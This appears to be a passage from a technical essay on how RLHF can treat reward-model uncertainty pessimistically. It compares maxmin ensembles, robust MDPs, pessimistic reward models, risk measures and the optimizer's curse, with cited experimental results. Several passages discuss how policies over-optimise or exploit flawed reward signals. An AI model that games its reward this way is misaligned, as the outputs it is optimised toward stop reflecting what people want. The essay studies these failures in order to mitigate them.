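The per-policy minimum takes a policy's expected reward under each model and then the lowest of these, so a policy is worth min_i E_π[r_i(y)]. An even mix of C and D is now worth 0.5, because its expected reward is 0.5 under either model. No policy does better, because a policy's lower expected reward cannot exceed its average over the two models, and that average is at most 0.5 (it is 0.5 for C and for D, and 0.4 for E).

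The per-policy and per-response minimums are both maxmin rules, but their ambiguity sets differ. The per-policy set contains the two models' reward functions. (Adding their weighted averages changes nothing, because a weighted average of two values is never below the lower one.) The per-response minimum can take C's score from one model and D's from the other, so its set also includes a function that gives both C and D 0, which neither model does.

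Schmeidler defined uncertainty aversion by a preference for hedging, and only the per-policy minimum produces that preference. C and D are worth 0 each under both rules. The per-policy agent values the mixture at 0.5, so it strictly prefers it. The per-response agent values the mixture at 0 and is indifferent, because it maximises expected reward with r_low as its reward function.

Some ambiguity aversion remains in the per-response rule, which ranks E above both C and D. An agent that put a single probability p on model 1 would need p below 0.4 to rank E above C and 1 − p below 0.4 to rank E above D. These conditions cannot both hold, for the same reason as in Ellsberg's two-urn problem.

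Bariletto, Nguyen and Ho (2025), in *Data-Driven DRO and Economic Decision Theory*, describe the maxmin rule as a game against a malignant Nature that moves after the agent has selected its act. Under the per-policy minimum, the act is a policy, and Nature must choose the reward model before the agent samples a response, so randomising helps. Under the per-response minimum, Nature chooses after the response is sampled. What people want does not depend on the agent's random sampling, which favours the per-policy minimum.

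The case for the per-response minimum depends on how ensemble members go wrong. The per-policy minimum treats each model as a complete hypothesis, right about every response or not right at all. That makes sense if model 1 learned from one group of raters and model 2 from another, but not if the models differ only in their random seed. Model 1 may then overrate C while model 2 overrates D, in which case both responses and the hedge between them have a true reward of 0, and E was the right choice. Coste and colleagues argue that the lowest score protects the policy as long as at least one member does not overestimate the true reward, and it can be a different member for each response. If every response has such a member, then E_π[r_low] is at most E_π[r*] for every policy. The per-policy minimum has no such guarantee. I think this makes the per-response rule more defensible for ordinary seed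 ensembles, although it is less faithful to the economic theory.

It is also the one that Coste and colleagues and most other developers use, for practical reasons. Reinforcement learning needs a score for each sampled response, and best-of-n sampling returns a single response, so there is nothing to mix.

The lowest score tends to fall as the ensemble grows. If the members' scores for a response behave like independent normal draws, the lowest of 5 is on average 1.16 standard deviations below the mean, the lowest of 10 is 1.54 below, and the lowest of 100 is 2.51 below. Training more models therefore makes the agent more cautious, even without new evidence about people. Bariletto and colleagues note that the size of a maxmin set reflects both how little the agent knows and how averse it is to ambiguity, but in a reward ensemble the size also depends on the available computing power.

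*A Unifying Lens on Reward Uncertainty in RLHF* (Hahami, Zimmermann and colleagues, 2026) avoids this with a softer rule. It replaces the minimum with the entropic value of a response's uncertain score, setting θ equal to the KL coefficient β. In the paper's robust interpretation, an adversary may shift probability towards the low scores but incurs a KL penalty for doing so. The ensemble mean and the lowest score are the two extremes of the entropic value. Under this rule, enlarging the ensemble makes the estimate of the same quantity more precise instead of continually lowering it. The rule still applies to each response separately, so it gives the agent no reason to hedge.

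### Robust decision processes

An agent that writes software or books travel takes many actions in a row, and so one must decide which of its rewards the adversary can change independently. The standard model is a Markov decision process. It has states s, actions a, a probability P(s′|s, a) for each possible next state, a reward r(s, a), and a discount factor γ below one that makes later rewards count for less. A robust Markov decision process with uncertain rewards replaces r with an ambiguity set R, and the agent solves

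max over π, min over r in R, of E_π[ Σ γ^t r(s_t, a_t) ].

A single prompt is the special case with one state and one step.

Planners usually solve an ordinary decision process by working backwards from the values of later states. The robust Bellman equation does the same against an adversary:

v(s) = max over π_s, min over r_s in R_s, of Σ_a π_s(a) [ r_s(a) + γ Σ_s′ P(s′|s, a) v(s′) ].

Here π_s is the policy's distribution over actions in state s, and R_s contains the lists of rewards that are possible there. The equation lets the adversary choose afresh in each state. This is harmless if the set is rectangular, meaning that rewards allowed in separate states can be combined freely. A stricter kind of rectangularity also lets the adversary choose separately for each action. Without rectangularity, robust decision processes can be computationally intractable. Rectangularity also affects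 whether a maxmin agent keeps to its own plans.

The shape of the uncertainty set determines whether the agent hedges. Suppose each action's true reward lies within α(s, a) of the learned reward, independently of all the others. The adversary then picks the bottom of each interval whatever the policy, so the agent maximises r̂(s, a) − α(s, a), where α(s, a) is a fixed deduction. Derman, Geist and Mannor (2021), in *Twice regularized MDPs and the equivalence between robustness and regularization*, note that a deterministic policy is optimal in this case. Using the lowest ensemble score as the reward is an example, with a deduction equal to the gap between a response's mean and lowest scores.

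Now suppose the adversary has one budget per state. It may add any list of errors e to the rewards in that state as long as √(Σ e(a)²) is at most α. By the Cauchy–Schwarz inequality, the most it can take from the policy is

α‖π_s‖, where ‖π_s‖ = √( Σ π_s(a)² ),

and it does so by setting e = −α π_s/‖π_s‖, which takes most from the actions the policy favours. Derman and colleagues derive exactly this penalty. The norm is 1 for a policy that always takes one action and 1/√n for a policy that spreads evenly over n actions, so spreading reduces the loss. *Efficient Policy Iteration for Robust Markov Decision Processes via Regularization* (2022) points out that penalties like this push policies towards randomness.

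In the earlier example, the two responses have learned rewards of 1.1 and 0.8. With α at 1, the best policy gives the first response 61% of the time. Each response then has a worst-case reward of 0.259, so the agent is indifferent between them, as it is under the KL penalty. With α at 0.5, the first response's share rises to 73%. Once α is no larger than 0.3, the gap between the two learned rewards, the agent always gives the first response. A KL-penalised agent with an even reference policy would always leave some probability on the second.

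In *Solving Non-rectangular Reward-Robust MDPs via Frequency Regularization*, Gadot, Derman and colleagues (2023) give the adversary a single budget for the whole reward function. The penalty now depends on d_π(s, a), the discounted frequency with which the policy visits state s and takes action a there. The three cases compare as follows, where d_π(s) is the sum of d_π(s, a) over actions.

| What the adversary controls | Penalty | What the agent can hedge across |
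|---|---|---|
| A separate interval for each action | Σ d_π(s, a) α(s, a) | Nothing |
| A separate ball for each state | Σ d_π(s) α_s ‖π_s‖ | Actions within a state |
| One ball for the whole reward function | α ‖d_π‖ | Actions and states |

A variant of the C, D and E example shows why hedging across states matters. Two prompts arrive equally often, and each can be answered with C, D or E, scored as in the earlier table. An agent deterministically answers the first prompt with C and the second with D. If one of the two models is right about both prompts, this policy averages 0.5 whichever model it is. If the adversary can pick a different model for each prompt, its worst-case average is 0.

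The robust Bellman equation gives the wrong answer for a linked set like this. Gadot and colleagues prove that it returns the value for the smallest rectangular set containing the original, which can be much larger and makes the agent too cautious. They also show that rectangularity is unnecessary when only the rewards are uncertain. A policy that stays the same over time can be optimal for any compact convex set, and for a single norm ball their gradient method converges to the best robust policy.

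They also compared the two kinds of set in a small decision process. The test rewards came from a normal distribution with correlated errors, which the agents did not know about. Over 1,000 draws, the policy trained with one budget for the whole reward function did better in the worst 5% of cases than the policy trained with a budget for each state, and it was less sensitive to the choice of α. This is unsurprising because correlated errors suit a linked set, but errors in learned rewards are often correlated. A reward model that overrates length probably does so on most prompts, whereas a rectangular set allows for a bias towards long answers on one prompt and against them on the next.

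Rectangular sets remain popular because they require little computation. On a five-by-five grid, with both rewards and transitions uncertain, Derman and colleagues took 54.8 seconds to evaluate one policy by solving for the worst case at every step, and 0.02 seconds using the equivalent penalty. But computational convenience is a poor guide to what an agent should doubt, and all of these models still require someone to supply the radius α.

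### Sets built from preference data

Preference data can supply the set directly. Let L_D(r) be the total Bradley–Terry loss of reward function r on the comparisons, and keep every function in some class that fits nearly as well as the best one:

R_D = { r : L_D(r) ≤ lowest loss + ε }.

Suppose ε is 2 and raters preferred one response to another in 60% of comparisons. After 10 comparisons, the set contains score gaps from about −0.87 to 1.80, so some of its members rank the other response higher. After 1,000 comparisons, the range is 0.28 to 0.54, and every member gives the same ranking. If nobody has compared a response, its score can be anything the class allows. The agent treats the set much as a sensible person treats Urn I after many draws. *Information-Theoretic Reward Modeling for Stable RLHF* (2025) interprets its penalty as pessimism by using a confidence set of this general kind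 for rewards that are linear in a model's learned features.

Searching such a set for the worst member is impractical when the members are large neural networks. Liu, Lu and colleagues (2024), in *Provably Mitigating Overoptimization in RLHF*, replace the hard limit with a charge for fitting the data badly:

max over π, min over r, of η( E_π[r] − E_b[r] − β KL(π‖π0) ) + L_D(r).

Here L_D is the average loss, E_b[r] is the expected reward of a baseline policy, and η sets the weight of the pessimism. The adversary may propose any reward function in the class, but it benefits from lowering the policy's reward only if accuracy on the comparisons does not fall too much. Subtracting the baseline's reward removes the problem that reward models have no natural zero. Economists call preferences of this form variational, and Bariletto and colleagues present them as a generalisation of the maxmin rule,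 in which the penalty is zero inside the set and infinite outside it.

Liu and colleagues then turn this game into something simple enough to train. If the class of reward functions is suitably convex, the order of the max and the min can change. The best policy for a given reward function is the familiar reweighting of π0, so one can write the reward in terms of the policy and eliminate it. What remains is

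DPO loss − ηβ × (average log-probability of the baseline's responses).

Direct preference optimisation (DPO) trains a policy on comparisons without a separate reward model, by treating β log(π/π0) as the reward. An extra term makes the policy imitate a baseline, in this case the preferred responses in the dataset.

In their smallest example, three responses have true rewards of 1, 0.5 and 0, and the only data is one comparison, in which the best response beat the middle one. DPO drives the middle response's probability to zero but does not determine how the rest is divided, so it may give the worst response, which was never compared with anything, half the time. The extra imitation term moves all the probability to the best response.

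The gains were modest on two series of chat models with about 7 billion parameters. GPT-4 preferred the new method's answers to DPO's in 56% and 54% of comparisons, on 150 test prompts each, which could be due to chance. Scores on the MT-Bench chat benchmark rose from 7.28 to 7.38 and from 7.69 to 7.92. These results also provide little evidence about ambiguity aversion, because the final method is DPO plus imitation of good answers, which other researchers had already tried without considering an adversary.

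Xu, Kang and colleagues (2025), in *Learning a Pessimistic Reward Model in RLHF*, keep the reward model and play the game explicitly. They call the KL penalty an "intuition-based method" that is too lenient on some policies and too harsh on others. Their procedure, PET, has no KL term and solves

min over r, max over π, of E_π[r] − E_ref[r] + λ L_D(r),

where π ranges over best-of-n policies and a larger λ means less pessimism. (They write β for λ.) Training starts from an ordinary reward model and repeats three steps.

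1. For each prompt in a batch, draw 64 responses from a fixed policy and keep the one that the current reward model scores highest.
2. Lower that response's score relative to the score of a reference response.
3. In the same update, keep the prediction loss on the human comparisons low.

The finished model predicted the comparisons as well as the ordinary one did. It therefore belongs to the set of reward models that fit the data nearly as well as the best one, and it gives low scores to responses the data do not support.

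The main experiment used one-billion-parameter Pythia models to summarise Reddit posts. The policies were trained with proximal policy optimisation (PPO), a standard reinforcement learning algorithm. The table gives each policy's win rate, with its divergence from the reference policy in brackets. The win rate is how often a larger language model judged the policy's summary better than one written by a person.

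| | With a KL penalty | Without a KL penalty |
|---|---|---|
| Ordinary reward model | 40.2% (9.2) | 7.2% (192.6) |
| Pessimistic reward model | 36.0% (11.6) | 40.8% (114.0) |

Without a KL penalty, the ordinary reward model produced a policy far worse than the starting policy, which won 25.6% of the time. The pessimistic reward model prevented this collapse. Its advantage over the usual method, an ordinary reward model with a KL penalty, is much smaller, at 0.6 points here and 0.9 points averaged over two seeds. The judge still preferred its summaries in 57% of direct comparisons. Using pessimism and a KL penalty together was worse than using either one alone.

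The divergence of 114 matters more for the argument than the win rate does. At the team's KL coefficient of 0.05, that policy would receive a penalty of 5.7 points of reward, compared with about 0.5 for the usual policy, even though the two are roughly equally good. Distance from π0 was a poor guide to how far the policy's responses had gone wrong, as one would expect if the KL penalty ignores the evidence.

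*Unifying Adversarial Robustness and Training Across Text Scoring Models* (2026) gives some support from larger models and a different kind of adversarial training. When judged by a language model, policies with 3 and 8 billion parameters won more often if they were trained on hardened reward models than on the ordinary reward model. They also tended to drift less from the reference policy under the same KL penalty.

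### How far the guarantees reach

Liu et al. and Xu et al. each prove that their method does nearly as well as any rival policy that the data cover, with a shortfall that shrinks as 1/√N for N comparisons. Xu et al. prove this only for rivals that are best-of-n policies. Coverage means roughly that a reward function accurate on the comparisons must also be accurate about the rival policy. The data do not have to cover bad responses. Both proofs assume that the true reward is in the class.

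Let r̂ be the reward function the game produces and π̂ the best policy for it. The argument splits π̂'s shortfall against a rival policy into three parts.

1. r̂ may underrate the rival, but coverage limits by how much.
2. Under r̂ itself, π̂ does at least as well as the rival, apart from any KL charge.
3. r̂ may overrate π̂. But the adversary could have chosen the true reward and did not, so r̂ can only overrate π̂ to the extent that it fits the data better.

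Part 3 requires r̂ to be the worst case for π̂ in particular. Liu and colleagues prove that it is, because their KL term leaves each reward function with a single best policy. PET drops that term, and the game alone doesn't guarantee the worst-case property. Suppose models 1 and 2 from the first example, and all their weighted averages, fit the data equally well. The reward function whose best policy scores lowest is the even average, under which C and D are both worth 0.5. Always giving C is a best policy for that function, but it earns 0 if model 2 is right. The KL term, which Xu and colleagues criticise as excess caution, prevents such ties and so produces the hedge. Their proof assumes the worst-case property without establishing it, so their theorem needs a further condition to rule out these ties.

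The best experimental result, which used PPO, also falls outside the theorem, which covers only best-of-n policies. Choosing the best of 64 responses gives a KL divergence from the original policy of about 3.2, by the usual formula log n − (n − 1)/n, while PPO reached 114. The reward model's pessimism evidently carried over to responses unlike those it trained on, at least for short summaries and small models, but the theory does not guarantee this.

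These methods answer the complaint that a KL penalty ignores the data, insofar as they take account of where the evidence lies. If the comparisons cover summaries well and medical advice badly, the adversary can lower scores for medical advice with almost no loss of accuracy, while lowering the scores of good summaries would reduce accuracy substantially. The methods therefore don't automatically penalize moving π towards responses that raters have examined closely.

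Both teams fixed the weight of the pessimism in advance, at η = 0.005 and λ = 10, so it does not depend on the amount of evidence. Ten times as many comparisons of the same kind would leave each reward function's average loss about the same, so the adversary could choose from nearly as wide a range of reward functions. The theorems avoid this by making η shrink as 1/√N and λ grow as √N. A hard limit on the total loss, as in R_D, narrows that range as comparisons accumulate, without any such adjustment.

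More comparisons of the same kind also do little to reduce ambiguity about responses that nobody has compared. *Theoretical Foundations and Effective Algorithms for Policy-Aware Simulator Learning* (2026) proposes a similar game between policy and reward model. Between rounds, the developer collects new human comparisons and retrains the reward model on everything gathered so far. The agent can then reduce ambiguity that its policy would otherwise exploit.

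## The view that pessimism is risk aversion

The maxmin rule values a response by its lowest score under any reward function being considered, however improbable that function is. If 99 of 100 models give a response 3 points and one gives it −2, the response is worth −2, the same as if the models were evenly split. A developer who has some idea which errors are likely would want to use that knowledge. On the risk view, the agent accepts a probability distribution over reward functions and is averse to the low rewards in its tail.

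### The case for using probabilities

The comparisons themselves supply a distribution. With L_D(r) again the total Bradley–Terry loss, the probability of the data under r is exp(−L_D(r)), so Bayes' rule gives

P(r | D) ∝ P(r) exp(−L_D(r)),

where P(r) is the plausibility of r before anyone compared anything. If two reward functions start out equally plausible and one has a loss 2 points higher, it ends up e^(−2), or about 14%, as probable as the other. A set that admits every function within 2 points of the best fit counts such a function in full and ignores one that fits very slightly worse. The distribution has no such edge, and like the set it narrows as comparisons accumulate. Developers usually approximate it with an ensemble, with a Bayesian final layer, or with a reward model that outputs a spread alongside each score.

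The best argument for discounting uncertain reward is that reward scores may not show how people weigh gains against losses. If the scores already did, the discount may seem to count the same loss twice. In a Bradley–Terry model, the difference between two responses' scores is the log-odds that raters prefer one to the other. A response three points ahead wins 95% of the time, but no rater has said whether a certain, middling answer is better than a coin toss between an excellent answer and a harmful one. Utility theory bases its scale on choices like that one, which involve risk. If people mind a fall from 0 to −2 more than they welcome a rise from 1 to 3, a cautious agent represents them better than a risk-neutral one. The developer can't tell from the comparisons how much more they mind it, and so must either guess or ask raters to choose between gambles.

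### Three ways to charge for spread

Let X be a response's uncertain reward, with mean μ and variance σ². Three rules are common.

- The variance penalty values it at μ − λσ², where λ sets the severity.
- Conditional value at risk (CVaR) is the average over the worst fraction τ of outcomes. For any distribution it equals the maximum over c of c − E[max(c − X, 0)]/τ.
- The entropic value is −θ log E[exp(−X/θ)].

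The entropic value is equivalent to ordinary expected utility with the utility function −exp(−x/θ). It is the amount of certain reward that an agent with this utility finds exactly as good as the gamble.

CVaR equals a threshold c, set at the edge of the bad tail, minus 1/τ times the average shortfall below c. *Robust Risk-Sensitive Reinforcement Learning from Corrupted Human Feedback* (2026) gives an equivalent form, the lowest expected reward over all reweightings that multiply no outcome's probability by more than 1/τ. This standard measure of risk can therefore also be read as a worst case. The same is true of the entropic value, so it is hard to infer from an agent's choices whether it is averse to risk or to ambiguity.

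Response A scores 1 under all five models, and response B scores 3, 3, 3, 0 and −2. With equal weights, B has a mean of 1.4 and a variance of 4.24. In the table, λ equals 1/(2θ), which makes the variance penalty comparable with the entropic value.

| Rule | Value of B | Choice |
|---|---|---|
| Mean | 1.4 | B |
| Variance penalty, θ = 10 | 1.19 | B |
| Entropic value, θ = 10 | 1.18 | B |
| Entropic value, θ = 1 | −0.54 | A |
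| Variance penalty, θ = 1 | −0.72 | A |
| Average of the worst two (τ = 0.4) | −1 | A |
| Minimum | −2 | A |

The entropic agent switches from A to B when θ passes about 5.65. An agent that uses the tail average is indifferent when the tail covers the four lowest scores, since (−2 + 0 + 3 + 3)/4 = 1, and chooses B when it covers more. With five models, any tail of 20% or less contains only the lowest score, so a dislike of rare disasters can't be distinguished from the maxmin rule in such a small ensemble.

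The risk rules behave differently from the minimum on the hundred models from the opening example. At θ = 1, the response that 99 models score at 3 and one scores at −2 has an entropic value of 2.09, so even a fairly cautious agent prefers it to A.

### One formula behind several rules

Coste and colleagues used the mean, the minimum and the variance penalty as three separate ways to combine an ensemble. Hahami and colleagues showed that all three come from the entropic value. Write the uncertain reward as μ + e, where e has mean zero. Then

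E[exp(−r/θ)] = exp(−μ/θ) E[exp(−e/θ)],

and for large θ the last factor is close to 1 + σ²/(2θ²). Taking −θ times the logarithm gives μ − σ²/(2θ). Keeping more terms gives

μ − σ²/(2θ) + κ₃/(6θ²) − κ₄/(24θ³) + …,

where κ₃ measures skew and κ₄ measures how heavy the tails are compared with a normal distribution. The three rules follow.

1. As θ grows, every term after the first vanishes and leaves the mean.
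2. Stopping after the second term gives the variance penalty with λ = 1/(2θ). This is exact if the reward is normally distributed, because the later terms are then zero.
3. For small θ, let m be the lowest of K scores. The entropic value equals m − θ log( (1/K) Σ exp(−(r_i − m)/θ) ). The lowest score contributes 1 to the sum and no term exceeds 1, so the value lies between m and m + θ log K. As θ shrinks, it approaches the minimum.

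B's scores are skewed downwards, with κ₃ about −5.95. At θ = 10 the third term is −0.01, which accounts for the gap between the variance penalty's 1.19 and the entropic value of 1.18. The shortened series is inaccurate at small θ. At θ = 0.5 the variance penalty gives B a value of −2.84, lower than any model's score, while the entropic value is −1.20. Hahami and colleagues plot the same failure for ten models, where eight score a response highly and two flag it as bad.

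They still recommend the variance formula for small ensembles, arguing that a handful of models gives a poor estimate of skew and tails. But the variance estimate is also poor, and they calculate its relative error as about 71% with five models.

### Why a Bayesian derivation reverses the sign

Hahami and colleagues also derive a score that rewards uncertainty instead of penalising it. The derivation takes three steps and starts from a method that treats control as a problem of inference.

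1. Shift the rewards so that the highest possible one is zero, and suppose that a response with reward r "succeeds" with probability exp(r/β).
2. Average over the uncertain reward, which makes the chance of success E[exp(r/β)].
3. Treat π0 as a prior over responses and condition on success. The resulting policy is proportional to π0(y) E[exp(r/β)].

This is the usual KL-penalised policy with β log E[exp(r/β)] as the score, which is never below the mean reward. For B with β = 1, the score is 2.51.

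In the derivation, we assume that the response succeeded and infer which response the agent probably gave. The assumed chance of success rises more and more steeply with the reward, so a response that might be superb explains a success better than a reliably decent one. The optimism comes from the shape of that curve, not from Bayes' rule. An agent with the same beliefs that maximises expected reward minus the KL penalty would use each response's mean reward.

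The same expression appeared earlier as the highest value of the KL-penalised objective. In that case the spread was across responses, which the agent can choose among, but here it is across reward functions, and the agent cannot choose which one is true.

When θ equals β, as in Hahami and colleagues' pessimistic rule, a policy multiplies each π0(y) by an average of the factors exp(r_i/β) from the individual models. The three treatments of uncertainty differ only in the type of average, which is arithmetic for the optimistic score, geometric for the ensemble's mean score and harmonic for the pessimistic score. If β is 1 and the reference policy gives A and B equally often, B's share is 82% under the optimistic score, 60% under the mean score and 18% under the pessimistic score.

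Setting θ to β removes a parameter, but it assumes that tolerance for reward risk should rise with restraint on drift. A developer who distrusts the reward model and raises β would make the agent less averse to disagreement between models. The recommended variance formula also becomes extreme when the drift penalty is weak. With β at 0.1, the weight on the variance is 5 and B is worth −19.8. Hahami and colleagues acknowledge that the two parameters have distinct roles and need not be equal, and they allow θ to be any multiple of β.

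### When a better response scores lower

Suppose two equally likely models score one response 0 and 10, and another 0 and 0. The first response is at least as good under both models. But its mean is 5 and its variance is 25, so the variance penalty ranks it below the second whenever λ exceeds 0.2. For scores of 0 and x, the penalised value is x/2 − λx²/4, which rises until x reaches 1/λ and is negative beyond 2/λ. So for every positive λ, the penalty ranks some pair of responses in the wrong order.

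The fault also affects response B. At θ = 1, the variance penalty gives it a value of −0.72. If the three favourable models scored it 1.5 instead of 3, its value would rise to −0.45. A policy trained on this signal could increase its reward by finding responses that those three models score lower and the other two score no higher.

Penalising the standard deviation instead only changes the threshold. Scores of 0, 0, 0, 0 and 10 have a mean of 2 and a standard deviation of 4, so any penalty weight above 0.5 ranks them below five scores of 0.

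In finance this is the Borch paradox. *Mean-Variance and Expected Utility* (2013) explains that if one asset dominates another in this sense, it must have the higher mean, but means and variances alone can never establish that it dominates. Variance penalties add up over independent gambles, which makes them convenient to apply one prompt at a time. *Stochastic Dominance Under Independent Noise* (2018) proves that, over a broad class of gambles, only the mean both adds up in this way and respects dominance. The entropic value does both for bounded scores, which is consistent with the theorem because the entropic value is minus infinity for some heavy-tailed gambles.

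Economists have fixed the variance rule by, in effect, capping high scores at the point where further gains would lower a response's value. The fixed rule gives B a value of −0.45 at θ = 1. *Strictly monotone mean-variance preferences with applications to portfolio selection* (2024) points out that this rule can give a response the same value after its scores improve. With λ at 0.5, it values scores of 0 and 2 the same as scores of 0 and 10. CVaR and the entropic value never rank a dominated response higher, so the objection rules out the variance rule but not the view that pessimism is risk aversion.

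### Planning with a distribution over rewards

*Inverse Reward Design* (Hadfield-Menell, Milli and colleagues, 2017) treats a hand-written reward function as evidence about what its designer wanted. In the paper's example, a designer named Alice writes a reward function for a robot that should reach a target and prefer dirt to grass. Her test worlds contain no lava, so she never mentions it. A candidate for the true reward function is more probable if the behaviour that Alice's function produces in her test worlds scores well under that candidate. Candidates that penalise lava and candidates that reward it fit equally well, so the robot remains uncertain about lava in particular.

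The robot then draws a sample of reward functions from this distribution and takes the path with the highest worst-case reward across the sample. In test worlds with 5% lava, it entered lava less often than a robot that took Alice's reward literally.

Hadfield-Menell and colleagues call this planning risk-averse, although the formula is maxmin. The label is partly justified. If the true reward function is one more draw from the same distribution as the N samples, the probability that it gives a path fixed in advance a lower reward than every sample does is 1/(N + 1). The lowest reward from 99 samples thus marks roughly the bottom 1%. A very improbable reward function seldom appears in the sample. *Risk-averse Batch Active Inverse Reward Design* (2023) keeps the label and describes worst-case planning as one way to obtain rewards with low variance.

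The robot also avoids unfamiliar things that might be good. Hadfield-Menell and colleagues give the example of a giant pot of gold and suggest that asking the designer would be better than staying away.

Brown, Niekum and Petrik (2020), in *Bayesian Robust Optimization for Imitation Learning*, consider worst-case planning too conservative for many tasks. A car should treat a strange object in the road as a hazard, but a robot vacuum cleaner need not avoid a strange patch of floor. They maximise

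w × (mean return) + (1 − w) × (CVaR of return),

where the return is the policy's total reward under each possible reward function. (They write λ for w, and describe a 5% tail as α = 0.95.) If the tail consists of the worst two models, B is worth 2.4w − 1, so the agent chooses it once w exceeds 83%.

Because this rule applies to whole policies, it can favour hedging. In the earlier example, where two models disagree about brief and thorough answers, an even mix of the two earns 0.5 under either model, while always giving brief answers has a worst-half average of 0. Assessing risk across whole policies is also useful in practice because errors may not average out over many prompts. If errors on separate prompts are independent, the variance of an agent's average reward over n prompts like B is 4.24/n, which soon becomes negligible as n grows. But if one of the five models is right about every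 prompt, the variance stays at 4.24 for any n.

Brown and colleagues tested the method on a factory's choice between replacing machine parts and leaving them alone. Leaving them alone had a low expected cost but a heavy tail that grew as the machine aged. The researchers drew 2,000 reward functions and set the tail at the worst 1%. The policy never replaced parts when all the weight was on the mean. Putting all the weight on the tail made it always replace them in the oldest state and sometimes in the two states before it. Intermediate weights slightly reduced expected return and greatly improved the tail. The researchers evaluated the policies on the same distribution they used for planning, so the experiment shows that the optimisation works but not that such a distribution is reliable. *Policy Gradient Bayesian Robust Optimization for Imitation Learning* (2021) extends the method to continuous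 control.

### Language models trained on uncertain scores

Some risk-averse training for language models addresses risk from the policy's randomness, not doubt about the reward. *Risk-Conditioned Fine-Tuning of Large Language Models* (2026) describes training on the worst fraction of a policy's sampled responses. That risk would remain even if the reward model were perfect.

Banerjee and Gopalan (2024), in *Towards Reliable Alignment*, did target doubt about the reward. They trained ten scoring heads on one frozen two-billion-parameter model, using about 50,000 comparisons, and scaled the KL penalty for each response by the variance σ²(y) of its scores:

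maximise E_π[r̂(y)] − β E_π[σ²(y) log(π(y)/π0(y))].

They state that the best policy is proportional to π0(y) exp(r̂(y)/(βσ²(y))), and liken the exponent to an investor's ratio of return to risk. That isn't quite the solution. The constant ν that makes the probabilities add up to one is also divided by the variance, which gives

π(y) = π0(y) exp( (r̂(y) − ν)/(βσ²(y)) − 1 ).

The correction reveals a direct preference for low variance. Suppose two responses have equal probability under π0 and scores of zero, but variances of 1 and 4. With β = 1, the stated formula gives each response half the probability, but the true optimum gives the lower-variance one 74%.

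The papers' main theorem concerns a simpler version of the method, with a quadratic limit on drift. If score errors are normal, unbiased and independent, with known variances, weighting by variance makes a policy less likely to end up worse than the reference. The benefit then comes from giving noisy estimates less influence, which could also appeal to a risk-neutral agent.

In the experiments, many GPT-2 policies were trained to continue snippets of film reviews and scored with a larger reward model. *Towards Reliable, Uncertainty-Aware Alignment* (Banerjee, Saha and Gopalan, 2025) repeated the test with 80 policies per method instead of 40.

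| | Ordinary PPO | Variance-aware PPO |
|---|---|---|
| 2024: mean reward (variance between policies) | 0.34 (0.060) | 0.22 (0.012) |
| 2025: mean reward (variance between policies) | 0.31 (0.076) | 0.34 (0.012) |
| 2025: share no better than the reference | 29% | 5% |

Both versions found much less variation between the cautious policies, but they differ on how much average reward was lost. In the 2024 version, the reference policy scored 0.19, so the cautious policies gained only a fifth as much over it as the ordinary ones did. If the rewards were roughly normal, about 39% of the cautious policies would have fallen below the reference, against 27% of the ordinary ones. The lower variance would not have made them safer, because their mean was also lower. The 2025 figures are far more favourable.

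Banerjee and colleagues also trained policies with 0.5 billion and 7 billion parameters, using Gemini and DeepSeek models to give each response an interval of scores. The share of policies that did no better than the reference fell by 5 to 29 percentage points across six set-ups. The training reward was a random draw from the interval and the true reward was its midpoint, so the noise was unbiased and its variance known, which is the best possible case for the method.

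A distributional reward model outputs a probability distribution for each response instead of a single number. Sun, Cheng and colleagues (2025), in *Probabilistic Uncertain Reward Model*, gave an eight-billion-parameter model two outputs, a mean μ and a standard deviation σ. The model predicts the probability that one response beats another by averaging the Bradley–Terry formula over the two responses' normal distributions. It learns from ordinary comparisons.

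They then trained a three-billion-parameter policy with several kinds of reward signal. GPT-4o mini judged its answers against GPT-4o's.

| Reward signal | Highest win rate | Training step of the peak |
|---|---|---|
| Ordinary reward model | 49.1% | 640 |
| Mean of five models | 47.0% | 896 |
| Mean minus variance penalty | 47.8% | 896 |
| Minimum of five models | 50.3% | 896 |
| Probabilistic reward model with penalty | 54.7% | 960 |

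This is some of the better evidence that a distribution can delay over-optimisation. Sun and colleagues subtracted ten times the average overlap between a response's reward distribution and those of other responses, which worked better than penalising σ itself but is not a standard measure of risk. A response whose mean lies far above all the others overlaps with few of them and so counts as certain, which means an exploit with an extreme score could escape the penalty.

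### Whether the probabilities can be trusted

The risk view requires a calibrated distribution, one in which rewards with a stated 5% probability occur about 5% of the time. Calibration is hard to learn from comparisons. If one response beats another 75% of the time, the data fit either a gap of 1.1 points with no spread or a gap of about 2.2 points with a standard deviation of 2 for each response. Repeating the comparison between those two responses can't distinguish these explanations, so the learned standard deviation σ depends on how the model generalises from other pairs. Part of σ may also reflect disagreement between raters, which can persist even when their average opinion is known exactly.

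Hahami and colleagues add that the standard loss treats narrow and overwhelming preferences as the same label, which harms calibration. They suggest collecting degrees of confidence instead. *RewardUQ* reports that a reward model's size and initialization have the largest effect on the quality of its uncertainty estimates, and that most earlier work could have benefited from different design choices. Its tests measure calibration on held-out preferences because nobody observes the true reward. An ensemble can also be confidently wrong when its members share an error.

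Optimisation can also make a reward model's uncertainty estimates unreliable. Pan, Yang and colleagues (2026), in *Uncertainty-Aware Reward Modeling for Stable RLHF*, use held-out data to calibrate an interval around each score, and give responses with wide intervals less influence on training. They prove that the intervals contain the true reward at a chosen rate if new responses are exchangeable with the calibration data, meaning roughly that they come from the same source. But training moves the policy towards different responses, so the guarantee no longer applies to the responses where over-optimisation occurs and caution is needed.

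Small errors in the weights can change a decision. An entropic agent with θ = 10 chooses B when each of the five models has a 20% chance of being right, but chooses A if the fifth model's chance is 24% and the others share the rest equally. A developer who cannot tell 20% from 24% has no single distribution that settles the choice, and is in the same position as someone betting on Ellsberg's Urn I.

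## The view that pessimism corrects estimation error

On this view, pessimism is part of estimating well. The highest scores tend to be overestimates, so even an agent that doesn't mind risk or ambiguity may choose a lower-scoring response over a higher-scoring one.

### The optimiser's curse

*The Optimizer's Curse* (Smith and Winkler, 2006) named the tendency of the option with the highest estimate to turn out worse than estimated. Suppose three responses all have a true reward of 0, and each is scored with independent normal noise of mean 0 and standard deviation 1. Each score is right on average, but the highest of the three averages 0.85, so an agent that picks the top scorer and believes its score will overestimate the reward by 0.85 on average. With 30 responses, the average overestimate is about 2.

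The curse weakens when the real differences between options are large compared with the noise. Smith and Winkler's 2007 correction to their paper considers an agent choosing among three options. When neighbouring true values are 1 apart, the expected disappointment is 0.54 and the agent picks the best option 73% of the time. When they are 3 apart, the expected disappointment is 0.07 and the agent picks the best option 98% of the time. The original paper gave 0.22 instead of 0.54 because of an error in the simulation.

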